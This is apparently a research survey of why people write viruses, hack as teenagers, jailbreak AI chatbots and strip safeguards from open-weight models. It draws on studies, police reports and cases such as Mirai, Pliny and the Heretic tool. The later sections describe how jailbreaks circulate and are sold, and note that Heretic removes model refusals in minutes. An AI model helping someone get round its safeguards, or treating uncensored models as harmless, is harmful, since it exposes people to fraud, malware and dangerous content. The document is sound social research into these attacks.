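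Kits like Kalamar's split virus writing between two people who may never meet. The kit's author needs skill but doesn't have to release a virus, while its user needs only the wish to see what happens. Gordon's interviews mostly cover people who could write a virus themselves. The college student respected other virus writers for their programming skill, and the former virus writer was angry at people who boasted without having any. A count of only the skilled writers in 2001 would have missed de Wit. Kits also make the in-the-wild ratio harder to interpret, because one bored person can produce dozens of variants in an evening without intending to spread any.

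### From fame to profit

Gordon's subjects hardly mentioned money as a motive, but within a few years it was the dominant one. Moore, Clayton and Anderson (2009), in *The Economics of Online Crime*, date the change to about 2004. Until then, they write, amateurs who wanted bragging rights caused much of the trouble online. Afterwards, criminals traded with each other on black markets, and each specialised in one part of the work.

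The security company Symantec saw the change in the malicious programs that its customers reported most often. Symantec (2006) found that 54% of these programs could expose confidential information, such as passwords, in the second half of 2004, and 80% could a year later, excluding a very common worm called Sober.X. In the first half of 2006, only 30 of the top 50 could do this, according to Scoop's *Cyber Attacks Targeting Home Users*, although Symantec may have counted differently. The measure also covers what a program could do, which may differ from what its author intended. Still, a program that records what people type while they visit their bank's website was probably not written for fun.

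Criminals moved into virus writing as the amateurs' conspicuous worms became rarer. A Symantec manager said in ASIS International (2006) that the company saw only six worms in 2005 that reached level three of its five-level severity scale.

New ways of making money are a good explanation for why criminals got involved. Symantec (2005) described a malicious program that installed advertising software on other people's computers and earned its author a fee each time. It also found networks of hijacked computers for hire, which customers could use to threaten online shops. A virus writer in 1994 had few such buyers. Specialisation helped too, because a programmer could now sell stolen card details to someone who knew how to turn them into cash. The profit motive also explains why attacks became harder to notice, since a thief loses money when the victim discovers the program and removes it.

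But none of this explains the amateurs, who had never written viruses for money and could have carried on as before. Better defences may have discouraged them. When Symantec connected computers to the Internet in late 2005, attackers took over an unpatched copy of Windows XP in about an hour on average, while fully patched copies survived the entire test, which lasted more than six weeks. Patches work well against worms that break in through a software flaw, as Morris's did, but less well against a worm like de Wit's, which spread by e-mail and relied on people to open it. Sober.X, the most widely reported malicious program of late 2005, also spread by e-mail.

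The timing is also a problem. In May 2004, when online crime was already becoming an industry, a German teenager named Sven Jaschan released the Sasser worm. It hit as many as 18 million computers in under a week, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005), so amateurs could evidently still cause enormous disruption. Ageing out cannot explain a sudden decline either, because people had been ageing out all along and others had taken their places. If the number of amateurs really fell, something must have reduced the number of newcomers or drawn them to other pastimes.

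The number of amateur virus writers may not have fallen much. Security companies count malicious programs, not the people who write them, and a criminal group working full time can release far more programs than a schoolboy can in his spare time. Even if there were as many amateurs in 2006 as in 1996, their programs would have made up a much smaller share of what Symantec saw. Nobody followed enough virus writers through those years to find out how many turned to crime, took ordinary jobs or lost interest.

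## What drew young people into hacking, and who went on to do serious harm?

By the 2010s police were meeting many young hackers, and some officers began asking them how they had started. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime, interviewed former offenders at length about their motives and histories. Its 2017 report, *Pathways Into Cyber Crime*, drew on eight of these interviews, academic studies, and what officers had learned on about 80 visits to warn people to stop. The NCA acknowledged that eight interviews was a small number.

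The same report gives 17 as the average age of suspects in the agency's cybercrime investigations in 2015, compared with 37 in its drugs cases and 39 in its fraud cases, according to Professional Security. The Home Office told Parliament that the average had been 24 a year earlier. The drop probably came from a change in which cases the agency took on, since hackers as a whole can't have become seven years younger in a year.

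Few of the young offenders were trying to make money. They mostly wanted to complete a challenge and prove themselves to their peers. One said he had looked up to the forum users with the best reputations, and that hacking "made me popular, I enjoyed the feeling". He later went to prison for computer misuse and fraud, so someone who starts out wanting status can still end up stealing. Another, caught running booters, told police, "I was driven by my curiosity", according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*.

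### From game cheats to crime

Some of the offenders started on websites about cheating in computer games or modifying them, then moved to hacking forums. They could find booters and programs for secretly controlling other people's computers, with step-by-step instructions, for little or no money. They seldom thought about the law, and each offence made the next one easier.

The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same motives and described the first step in more detail. Typically, an opponent uses a booter to knock a young player offline during a game. The player finds out how it works, tries it, and then uses it for revenge or to win. Some players don't know this is a crime, partly because sellers advertise booters as legal tools for testing a network.

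So revenge and wanting to win can lead someone into hacking as easily as curiosity can. But gaming alone is a poor predictor of cybercrime, because the vast majority of players never commit any. Girls and women make up about 40% of British gamers but less than 1% of the people referred to the agency's prevention programme, and the agency doesn't know why.

### Hacking as entertainment

Hackers who have never been in trouble with the police give similar reasons. In 1998 and 1999 the sociologist Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt interviewed 54 Israelis who called themselves hackers, only six of whom had a criminal record. *Hackers' accounts* (2005) concludes that hacking was a new form of entertainment, and often a social one. One woman compared it to stealing hot buns and chocolate milk from a shop with her friends as a child.

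*Meanings that Hackers Assign to their Being a Hacker* (Turgeman-Goldschmidt, 2008) found that the heavier offenders had committed more kinds of offence and were more likely than the rest to describe themselves as having been gifted, mischievous children. The lighter offenders mostly copied software. Many had tried breaking into a computer but didn't take to it, and they won admiration in other ways, such as by designing games or making short computer-generated films. The descriptions of childhood are adults' memories, and people who are proud of being rebels may remember themselves as more rebellious than they were.

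For several of the hackers, the pleasure wore off. Meir, who had committed eight types of offence before founding a technology company, said, "Once you know that everything's possible, it takes your desire away." Neli, who was 16, said that after a while the excitement fades "and you go on to something else". But Neli had also broken into websites belonging to Israel's enemies, and newspaper coverage made him a celebrity at school. Fame can give people a reason to continue after satisfying their curiosity.

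Psychologists use the idea of flow to explain more precisely how the pleasure might fade and return. Flow is being so absorbed in a task that one loses track of time, and people are most likely to feel it when a task is just hard enough for their skills. Voiskounsky and Smyslova (2003), in *Flow in Computer Hacking*, expected more skilled hackers to feel it more often. They surveyed 457 Russian-speaking volunteers, recruited through hacking websites, and found almost no connection between skill and flow. The correlation between flow and years of computer use was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

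Voiskounsky and Smyslova then used a computer to sort the volunteers into three groups. Two groups scored high on flow, one averaging 4 years of experience and the other 10. The third scored very low and averaged 5.3 years. The researchers concluded that hackers go through a crisis midway, when their skills and challenges stop matching, and that some then set themselves harder targets while others become ordinary programmers.

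The idea is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. The computer used the flow scores to form the groups, so it would naturally find groups with high and low scores. The low-flow group also had barely a year more experience than the beginners. Everyone answered only once, so the survey couldn't show anybody passing through a crisis.

### Who goes further?

The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi proposed that low self-control, a tendency to act on impulse and ignore consequences, explains nearly all crime. Hacking is hard for their theory to explain because it can take patience. Bossler and Burruss tested the theory on college students in *The general theory of crime and computer hacking* (2010). *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors*, a later study of an international sample of teenagers, found that low self-control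 predicted hacking whether or not the hacker had been caught. But according to *Exploring the Relationship between Low Self-Control, Social Learning, and Cybercrime*, self-control may matter less once researchers account for what people learn from their peers.

The most detailed figures come from the Netherlands. For *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people* (2022), Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman surveyed 12- to 25-year-olds on computing courses three times. About half admitted to at least one offence that can only be committed with a computer, such as hacking or deleting someone's data. The most common offence was guessing a password, and about a third of those who had done it had committed no other offence of this kind.

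The table puts the results of their second survey on a common scale. Each figure is the difference in how many types of offence two students admitted to, if they are alike except that one scores a standard deviation higher on a trait. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average student and one who outscores five-sixths of the class.

| Trait | Computer-only offences | Traditional offences |
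|---|---|---|
| Using computer skills to help others | +76% | +43% |
| Good social skills | +33% | +31% |
| Low self-control | +30% | +69% |
| Computing knowledge | +15% | −19% |
| Signs of computer addiction | +14% | +26% |

Low self-control was associated with both hacking and crimes such as theft, but less strongly with hacking. The best predictor of hacking was helping other people with computers. Students who broke rules online often did useful things there too, perhaps because they enjoyed both kinds of challenge.

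However, the table measures the variety of offences, not their seriousness. A student who once guessed a friend's password, once deleted a file and once copied some data would score higher than one who only broke into hospital computers, however often. In CEP's *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, Weulen Kranenbarg describes a different pattern among people she surveyed whom Dutch police had suspected of crimes. Cybercriminals who had not been victims of cybercrime themselves committed the more technically sophisticated offences. They had strong computing skills and more self-control than those who had also been victims. Impulsiveness may therefore help to explain who dabbles in hacking, but harder attacks require patience.

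The influence of friends is harder to assess. *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, an analysis of 725 Dutch computing students, found that having peers who offended was associated with every type of technical cybercrime it examined. Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman surveyed whole groups of classmates, so they could compare what students believed about their friends with what those friends admitted. In about half of the cases where a friend had committed a cybercrime, the student didn't know. Students' own offending was more closely related to what they believed about their friends than to what those friends admitted, and there was no clear sign that school friends led each other into hacking. Some students probably assume that everyone else is like them. The surveys couldn't check online friends in this way, so forums may still have the influence that the NCA's interviewees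 described.

Family life seems to restrain adults from cybercrime. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) followed 870 adults whom Dutch police suspected of a cybercrime at some point between 2000 and 2012. It compared the same person in different years, so fixed traits such as intelligence could not distort the result. The odds of being a cybercrime suspect were 31% lower in years when someone lived with a partner than in years alone, and 46% lower with a partner and children. Jobs and education had no clear effect. The odds were slightly higher in years when someone worked in computing, possibly because those jobs provide access and skills, but this could easily be chance.

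None of these studies recorded young people's motives and then tracked who went on to do serious harm. The closest evidence is a 2022 NCA report, which found that 8 of 67 young people involved in booter-style attacks (12%) went on to more serious cybercrime. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people referred to its prevention programme. Only six had a proven new computer offence by September 2025, too few to say what set them apart. But 144 had committed a new crime of some kind, and earlier crimes strongly predicted new ones. Of the 28 people with a previous common assault, 57% offended again, compared with 13% of everyone else. Of the 15 with a previous fraud offence, 40% did. The agency says the fraud result fits its officers' experience that hackers who want money need different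 handling from those who are curious. That may be right, but the result rests on only 15 people, and most of the new crimes were not hacking.

### Mirai

The Mirai botnet is an example of how motives can change. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled as a group. Mirai took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying manufacturers' default passwords, which many owners never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that it held 600,000 devices at its peak in late 2016.

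Three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. They were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in 2017. Jha and White had met through the game Minecraft. People who host Minecraft servers can earn good money from players, and they lose customers when an attack makes the game unusable, so rival hosts often attacked each other. Jha and White ran a company that sold protection against such attacks. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who identified Jha as one of Mirai's creators in January 2017, they also attacked hosts who bought protection from other companies.

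Jha had been attacking his own university, Rutgers, since 2014. He knocked its network offline during course registration and exams and taunted staff on social media about their poor defences. The attacks look like amusement mixed with a grievance, but he also urged the university to buy better protection, which his company sold. Rivalry shaped Mirai too. It removed competing malicious programs from the devices it infected, and its creators tried to get other people's botnets shut down. They used Mirai against competitors and people they disliked, and rented it out. By the winter they had moved on to a quieter scheme, using hijacked devices to fake clicks on advertisements, which earned them about $180,000 in bitcoin.

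At the end of September 2016, Jha published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai. He wrote in the post that he had made his money and was getting out because too many people were now looking at the kind of devices Mirai infected. He admitted a stronger reason in his plea agreement. If police found the code on his computer, he could say he had downloaded it like everybody else. So someone may release a tool to protect himself, even if the release also makes him famous.

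Others began using the code almost immediately. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that dozens of people were running their own versions. In October 2016 one version overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The likely target was Sony's PlayStation network. A person who was a minor at the time later pleaded guilty to taking part. In November a British man named Daniel Kaye disrupted about 900,000 German home routers while trying to add them to his botnet. A telecoms company in Liberia had paid him to attack a competitor.

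Nobody knows how many versions of Mirai have followed. In October 2025 Krebs reported that Aisuru, then the most powerful botnet of its kind, was still based on Mirai's code. Investigators could have learned a good deal about the attacks on Minecraft servers and Rutgers from the motives of Mirai's three creators, but almost nothing about Kaye's attack on Germany.

### Why large-scale cybercrime is boring

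Most people who publish or copy a tool don't build a business on it, and one reason may be that the work is dull. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues used interviews and posts from forums and chat channels to study people who run booters, botnets and online black markets. Running a booter mostly means keeping servers working, finding new ways to take payments, and dealing with customers who complain. It resembles a badly paid technical support job and earns little respect from other hackers. The paper quotes an operator who lost all motivation after almost a year because the work "wasn't challenging enough".

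The theory of flow would predict this, since a skilled person who does simple tasks all day soon gets bored. It also fits the experiments on curiosity, in which people lost interest once they knew the answer. Answering customers' messages for a second year still brings in money but offers little challenge, so large-scale cybercrime should gradually lose the people who got into it for fun.

Boredom gives victims only limited protection. Others can still use the code that people leave behind when they quit, and someone who cares only about money can hire people for the dull parts. A single attack can also do great harm before its author has time to get bored, as the Morris worm did.

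### How far can we trust what hackers say about their motives?

Nearly all of this evidence depends on hackers' own accounts, and a teenager talking to the police has good reason to leave out money. One NCA interviewee who had sold attack tools said a warning would have stopped him. He may have believed it, but it was also convenient to say. Hackers talking to each other have different reasons to mislead. One hacker told Turgeman-Goldschmidt, "We despise commercialism", and she thought that disdain for money let hackers feel superior to ordinary criminals.

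Answers also vary with how researchers ask. The NCA's interviewees stressed their reputation among their peers, but the Dutch suspects in Weulen Kranenbarg's survey chose curiosity and learning as motives, and hardly any chose impressing others or money. People may be embarrassed to tick a box saying they wanted to show off, even if they happily tell an interviewer how popular hacking made them. Researchers can check such answers against records of what people did, such as payments and private messages. In Jha's case, these records showed that there was a business behind what could have passed for a student's pranks.

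In September 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported that students had caused 57% of 215 insider data breaches in schools and colleges. In one case, three pupils aged 15 or 16 broke into a school system that held information on more than 1,400 students. They said they were interested in computer security and wanted to test their skills, and two of them belonged to a hacking forum.

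Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, helped to extort PowerSchool, a company that keeps records for schools. The stolen data covered more than 60 million students, and the ransom demand was about $2.85 million. A court sentenced Lane to four years in prison in October 2025. In August 2025, another court sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old from Florida, to ten years. Urban belonged to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, and had stolen at least $800,000 by taking over people's phone numbers and emptying their cryptocurrency accounts. According to Krebs, he was known in hackers' chat rooms for boasting about the unreleased rap songs he had stolen.

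## Who jailbreaks AI models, and why?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon began posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. To some it felt like a game, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Breaking into a computer usually takes some technical knowledge, but anyone who can write a clear sentence can attempt a jailbreak, including people who would never have become hackers.

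### Interviews with early enthusiasts

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make AI models misbehave. Their paper, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, came out in 2023, and PLOS ONE published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others. The video interviews averaged just under an hour, and the researchers asked many of the interviewees to demonstrate an attack.

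Many participants worked in software, security or research, for employers such as Microsoft and Google, and eight had doctorates. Others included an artist, a game designer, and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve women and non-binary people the researchers approached agreed to talk.

Most participants attacked models for fun, usually in their own time. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described a "trance state" of trial and error, in which he could spend an hour or two on something he had never meant to try. This sounds much like the flow that psychologists have looked for in hackers. Participants were also curious about what the models could do, and some set themselves games, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. When a model wouldn't write a fight between two fictional characters,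 one man asked for a harmless scene in which they discussed their feelings, and found it funnier than a fight.

Many also worried about what AI might do. One wanted to show the public that a clever opponent could easily defeat the safeguards, so that nobody would trust OpenAI's assurances that its models were under control. Others hoped for attention or work. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this", and another mentioned a joke made with ChatGPT that had reached 100,000 people on Twitter.

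The study is much less informative about malicious users. Someone quietly using a jailbreak to write scam e-mails was unlikely to be interviewed, because the researchers looked for people who posted openly, and those people recommended their acquaintances. The paper thanks 26 of its 28 participants by name, including one artist under a pseudonym. People with something to hide would probably have refused to be named.

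Inie and colleagues called the activity "red teaming", a military and security term for attacking your own side to find its weaknesses, although only four participants had used that name. They also defined it as non-malicious, so a scammer who jailbreaks a model doesn't count against their conclusion. They accepted that people can jailbreak with malicious intent, and that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The interviews are good evidence that some people jailbreak for fun without meaning harm, but they can't show what share of jailbreakers are like this. The interviews would have missed the extremists described in *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report on jailbreaking by the far right.

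### How many people do it

A survey can reach people who never post about jailbreaking. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had deliberately refused to, which was roughly two-thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. Since about 36% of the adults in the original sample used chatbots weekly, this suggests that nearly one British adult in ten had tried it by then.

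Of the 231 people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, 129 wanted to explore its limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted a particular piece of information. Many had more than one reason. The survey had no question about what the information was, so its results don't distinguish someone with a medical question from someone who wanted to build a bomb.

These figures cover far more than jailbreaking as a hobby. One person was writing a book when the chatbot objected to a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Arguing with a refusal is a natural reaction, and most people who do it probably don't think of themselves as jailbreakers.

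About 32% of the men had tried to get round a refusal, compared with 16% of the women. The gap is much wider among young people referred to Britain's cybercrime prevention programme, almost all of whom are male. Whatever keeps women out of hacking seems to have a weaker effect on jailbreaking, perhaps because people can try a jailbreak without joining a hacking forum or learning to program.

### Jailbreaking communities

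Far fewer people publish jailbreaks than try them. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared in the first year after ChatGPT's release on Reddit, Discord, and websites and datasets that collect prompts. Reddit's main forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found jailbreak prompts there from only 183 accounts, little more than 1% of the membership.

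Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 prompts over about eight months. The pattern is much the same among makers of uncensored models. Both counts are of accounts, and one person may have several. The 131 jailbreak "communities" often quoted from the study are groups of similarly worded prompts, not people.

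The communities have moved since then. In late 2023 most new jailbreak prompts in the collection came from prompt-sharing websites, but according to *PrompTrend* (2025), Discord was the source of 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks. In December 2025 Reddit banned the ChatGPT jailbreaking forum, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported, and X, formerly Twitter, announced terms of service that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. We don't know how many of the forum's members went elsewhere and how many lost interest.

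Money has also become more important. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the security company Open Measures describes jailbreaking as a former niche interest that now has a division of labour. People discover methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app. Virus writing also became commercial, but much more slowly. Hobbyists and criminals now use some of the same sites, so we can't tell which motive is more common by counting jailbreak posts.

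### What they ask for

Jailbreak prompts reveal little about what people want, because the same prompt can be combined with almost any request. Shen and colleagues tested the prompts with forbidden questions about subjects such as fraud and malware, but they used an AI model to write the questions. Researchers need records of conversations to find out what real users ask for.

*WildChat* (2024) is a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers publish. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as objectionable, it classed 88.5% as sexual. Users had copied many of the jailbreak prompts word for word from ones circulating online.

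Other evidence also suggests that sex is a common reason for jailbreaking. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service for role-playing with chatbots. Complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough far outnumbered complaints that they were too sexual, and some users asked for help getting round the filters. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used conversations that people had posted on a Korean forum after trying to test, outwit or seduce a social chatbot.

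None of this shows that dangerous requests are rare. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, so anyone planning a crime had a good reason to go elsewhere. The users were also anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they included unusually many heavy users. Moderation software that looks for sexual, hateful or violent language may miss a politely worded request for help with fraud.

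The same difficulty affects the largest study of such records, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which analysed 2.2 million conversations. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's messages were rated toxic. About 5% of conversations counted as successful or failed jailbreaks, and their language was hardly more complex than that of ordinary conversations. The researchers concluded that most users cannot get beyond a certain level of sophistication.

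But under this definition, a user who swore at a chatbot and got a rude joke back could count as a jailbreaker, while one who calmly tricked it into explaining a crime might not. Shen and colleagues found that prompts people had labelled as jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other prompts. So the larger study is better evidence that people can get offensive replies without much ingenuity than that jailbreakers have reached the limits of their skill.

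The conversations point to a kind of user who hardly appears in the interviews. Someone who wants a sex scene may not enjoy jailbreaking at all and would have no reason to do it if the chatbot allowed erotica, whereas someone who enjoys defeating safeguards would look for another rule to break.

### Pliny

The best-known enthusiast posts as Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak on X at 2:29 p.m. that day. In an interview with VentureBeat soon afterwards, Pliny said, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", and described each new jailbreak as a "personal victory" over the companies' researchers and resources.

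The challenge clearly appealed to Pliny, and the status probably did too, since posting a jailbreak within hours of a model's release publicly shows how quickly its author broke it. Belonging also mattered, as Pliny had started a Discord group with a handful of friends from Twitter, who set each other challenges. Pliny also gave political reasons, including freedom of information and a wish to avoid future conflict between humans and sentient AI, and did paid contract work that included some red teaming. It is hard to say which of these motives was the main one.

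Pliny also called public jailbreaking a service to AI companies, because it helps them find weaknesses. Virus writers used to make much the same argument about badly made software. The argument is somewhat stronger for jailbreaks, since companies pay people to look for them, and outsiders may have had no better option than to post what they found. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often had no way to report a jailbreak to a developer, and most of the existing channels imposed sweeping secrecy agreements. Still, Pliny could have shown that a jailbreak worked without publishing it.

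Pliny may have lost little by publishing a jailbreak. A company can fix a jailbreak it has seen, but Pliny claimed that none had ever been fully fixed, and that a few retries or small changes in wording could get an old one working again. If so, Pliny could get credit for a jailbreak and keep using it.

### How jailbreakers compare with virus writers

Jailbreakers and virus writers are most alike in how they earn a reputation. Some virus writers competed with antivirus researchers, and Pliny similarly regards AI companies' researchers as opponents. Within each group, people also learned from each other's work. One of Inie's participants compared the exchanges on Twitter to improvised comedy, in which people keep playing with the same idea.

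However, jailbreakers can more easily turn their reputation into a career. Some virus writers found computer jobs after they quit, but several of Inie's participants were already attacking models for a living, and contests and bounties now reward the same skill. Jailbreakers may therefore have less reason to quit when they reach adulthood.

Both groups also include a few inventors and many people who use what the inventors publish. Copying a jailbreak prompt takes even less skill than using a virus-making kit. In *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), Inie said that anyone with a computer and "a decent command of written language" could hack a model. Inie's study describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people without special training could jailbreak models effectively, though those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to do better.

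This is less true of the most dangerous requests. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that every leading model tested was still vulnerable, but that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Most of Inie's hobbyists spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Many would presumably give up before getting past the stronger safeguards, unless they could copy a published jailbreak.

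We can't assume that jailbreakers are as young as the early virus writers, who were mostly in their teens or early twenties. Inie's study reports ages only as numbered groups without saying what the numbers mean, but eight participants had doctorates, so the sample can't have been mainly teenagers. Grosse and Ebert surveyed only adults and found no clear difference between age groups. Character.AI had many under-age users, some of whom may well have tried to get round its filters, but none of these studies shows how many. The studies also didn't follow jailbreakers for long enough to show whether they stop as they get older.

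Secrecy is also hard to compare, because Inie's researchers looked for people who were open about what they did. Virus writers who released their work usually hid their identities. Some jailbreakers on Discord cared more about hiding their prompts, and asked others not to post them on public sites where they might attract attention. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Pliny published prompts but kept their real name private. But Pliny had less to fear than someone who released a virus after Morris's conviction. AI companies had sent Pliny warnings but imposed no bans, and Pliny knew of no clear law against jailbreaking.

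Virus writers and jailbreakers differ most in their contact with victims. A virus in the wild reaches strangers, even if its author never hears from them. A jailbreak usually affects one conversation, and only the person who typed it sees the result. One of Inie's participants asked about a private chatbot that says something rude: "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?"

The same man gave an example of how other people can get hurt. Someone had shown him a website that used AI to write and illustrate children's stories. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained how to trick it. The other person then did so, and the site began producing pictures of people with their heads cut off. Virus writers who published their code and left others to release it were in a similar position.

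Victims could confront virus writers, which helped turn the college student in Gordon's study against viruses. Only one of Inie's participants recalled being criticised for posting about jailbreaks, and the critic was someone who wished the participant hadn't publicised them, not a victim.

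## Who removes the safeguards from open-weight models, and what are the results used for?

People who remove safeguards often publish the results, so researchers can count them more easily than they can count jailbreakers. Most of this happens in the open. WYSU (2026) pointed out that people download the models and tools from Hugging Face and GitHub, a website for sharing software, and that neither is a black market. Representative Andy Ogles had said, after a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026, that some of the software was available on "kind of the black market".

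### Counting the makers

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything posted by 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Most of the others were blends of several models.

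At least 1,055 accounts made the originals. Most published only one model, while 22 accounts, about 2%, made 31% of the models. One account, huihui-ai, made 192. Another, MuXodious, altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the same website up to September 2025 and found 8,608 uncensored models, including copies, on 1,303 accounts. The search looked for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" in names and descriptions, so it may have included some role-playing models whose safeguards nobody had removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a third method and identified about 11,000. The totals cover different periods and use different definitions, but they are close enough to suggest that none is far off.

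Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to each of 20 models labelled uncensored. On average, they complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The test measured willingness to comply, and a model that complies can still give a useless answer.

Uncensored models are a small part of what people download. Hugging Face held more than 2 million models at the time, and fewer than one in 200 were uncensored. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model with its safeguards intact. One person may account for several downloads in either figure, for example by downloading the same model again on a new computer.

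### The people who make copies

The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the people who redistribute them. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackaged these models, and only 24% of makers also did any repackaging. Three accounts published 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and the largest, mradermacher, published 36% by itself. It takes conversion requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with requesters. Downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts serving 60.6% of them in Sokhansanj's data.

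Some redistributors don't seem particularly interested in whether a model refuses requests. The third-largest account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as uncensored. Another large account belongs to a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers. But Triangle104, the second-largest account, chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored".

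The average original had 2.4 repackaged copies, and huihui-ai's had more than nine each. Those copies are on other people's accounts, so they stay up if the original disappears. Copies of Triangle104's packages outlasted the account, though 10a Labs gave no count. Copying is concentrated in a few accounts, which affects what takedowns could achieve.

Redistribution also makes the damage a model could do depend less on its maker's persistence. Somebody may remove a model's safeguards out of curiosity, upload the result and forget about it. If a redistributor then converts it to run on home computers, people can keep using it long after its maker has lost interest. A computer virus could also outlast its author's interest, but it copied itself, whereas an uncensored model spreads because people find it useful enough to copy.

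### What happened when removal became easy

Until late 2025, removing safeguards took some understanding of how models work inside. Then Weidmann released Heretic, a tool that automated the process. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used it to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. People's motives presumably stayed much the same that autumn while the effort required fell sharply, so Heretic's release is a natural experiment on whether, and how strongly, that effort had deterred people.

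The difficulty of removing safeguards seems to have held many people back until the tool Heretic was released. In the 22 months before Heretic, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had ever made one rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 in that later period, which is about 90 new makers a month, compared with about 30 before.

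If the models' labels are accurate, Heretic accounts for about 180 of the 250 extra models a month. It was used for a little over half of new models. The other 155 or so a month were apparently made in other ways, and that is still well above the 22-month average of 89. Output may already have risen above that average by late 2025. Or some of the 155 may also have been made with Heretic, since 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of all originals and could not name the tool for another 17%.

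Two other findings support crediting Heretic with much of the surge. Sokhansanj found that growth in uncensored models was slowing in the months before Heretic appeared, so the surge doesn't look like a continuation of an existing boom. Models also hadn't generally become easier to alter. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones often, but not always, kept more of their refusals.

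More surprisingly, people who used Heretic were more likely to keep making models. Only 48.7% of them stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used retraining methods. Heretic users made 4.6 models each on average, while users of one common retraining method made 2.1. The true gap may be wider, because Heretic users had had only a few months to make a second model.

The fall in the share of makers who stopped after one model suggests that many of the earlier one-time makers stopped because the work was tedious or expensive, and would have made more if it had been easier. Loewenstein's theory of curiosity would have predicted a rise, because someone who only wants to know whether a model's refusals can be removed gets the answer from Heretic in an evening and should have little reason to do it again. A tool that removes the difficulty should also have put off people who enjoy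 a challenge.

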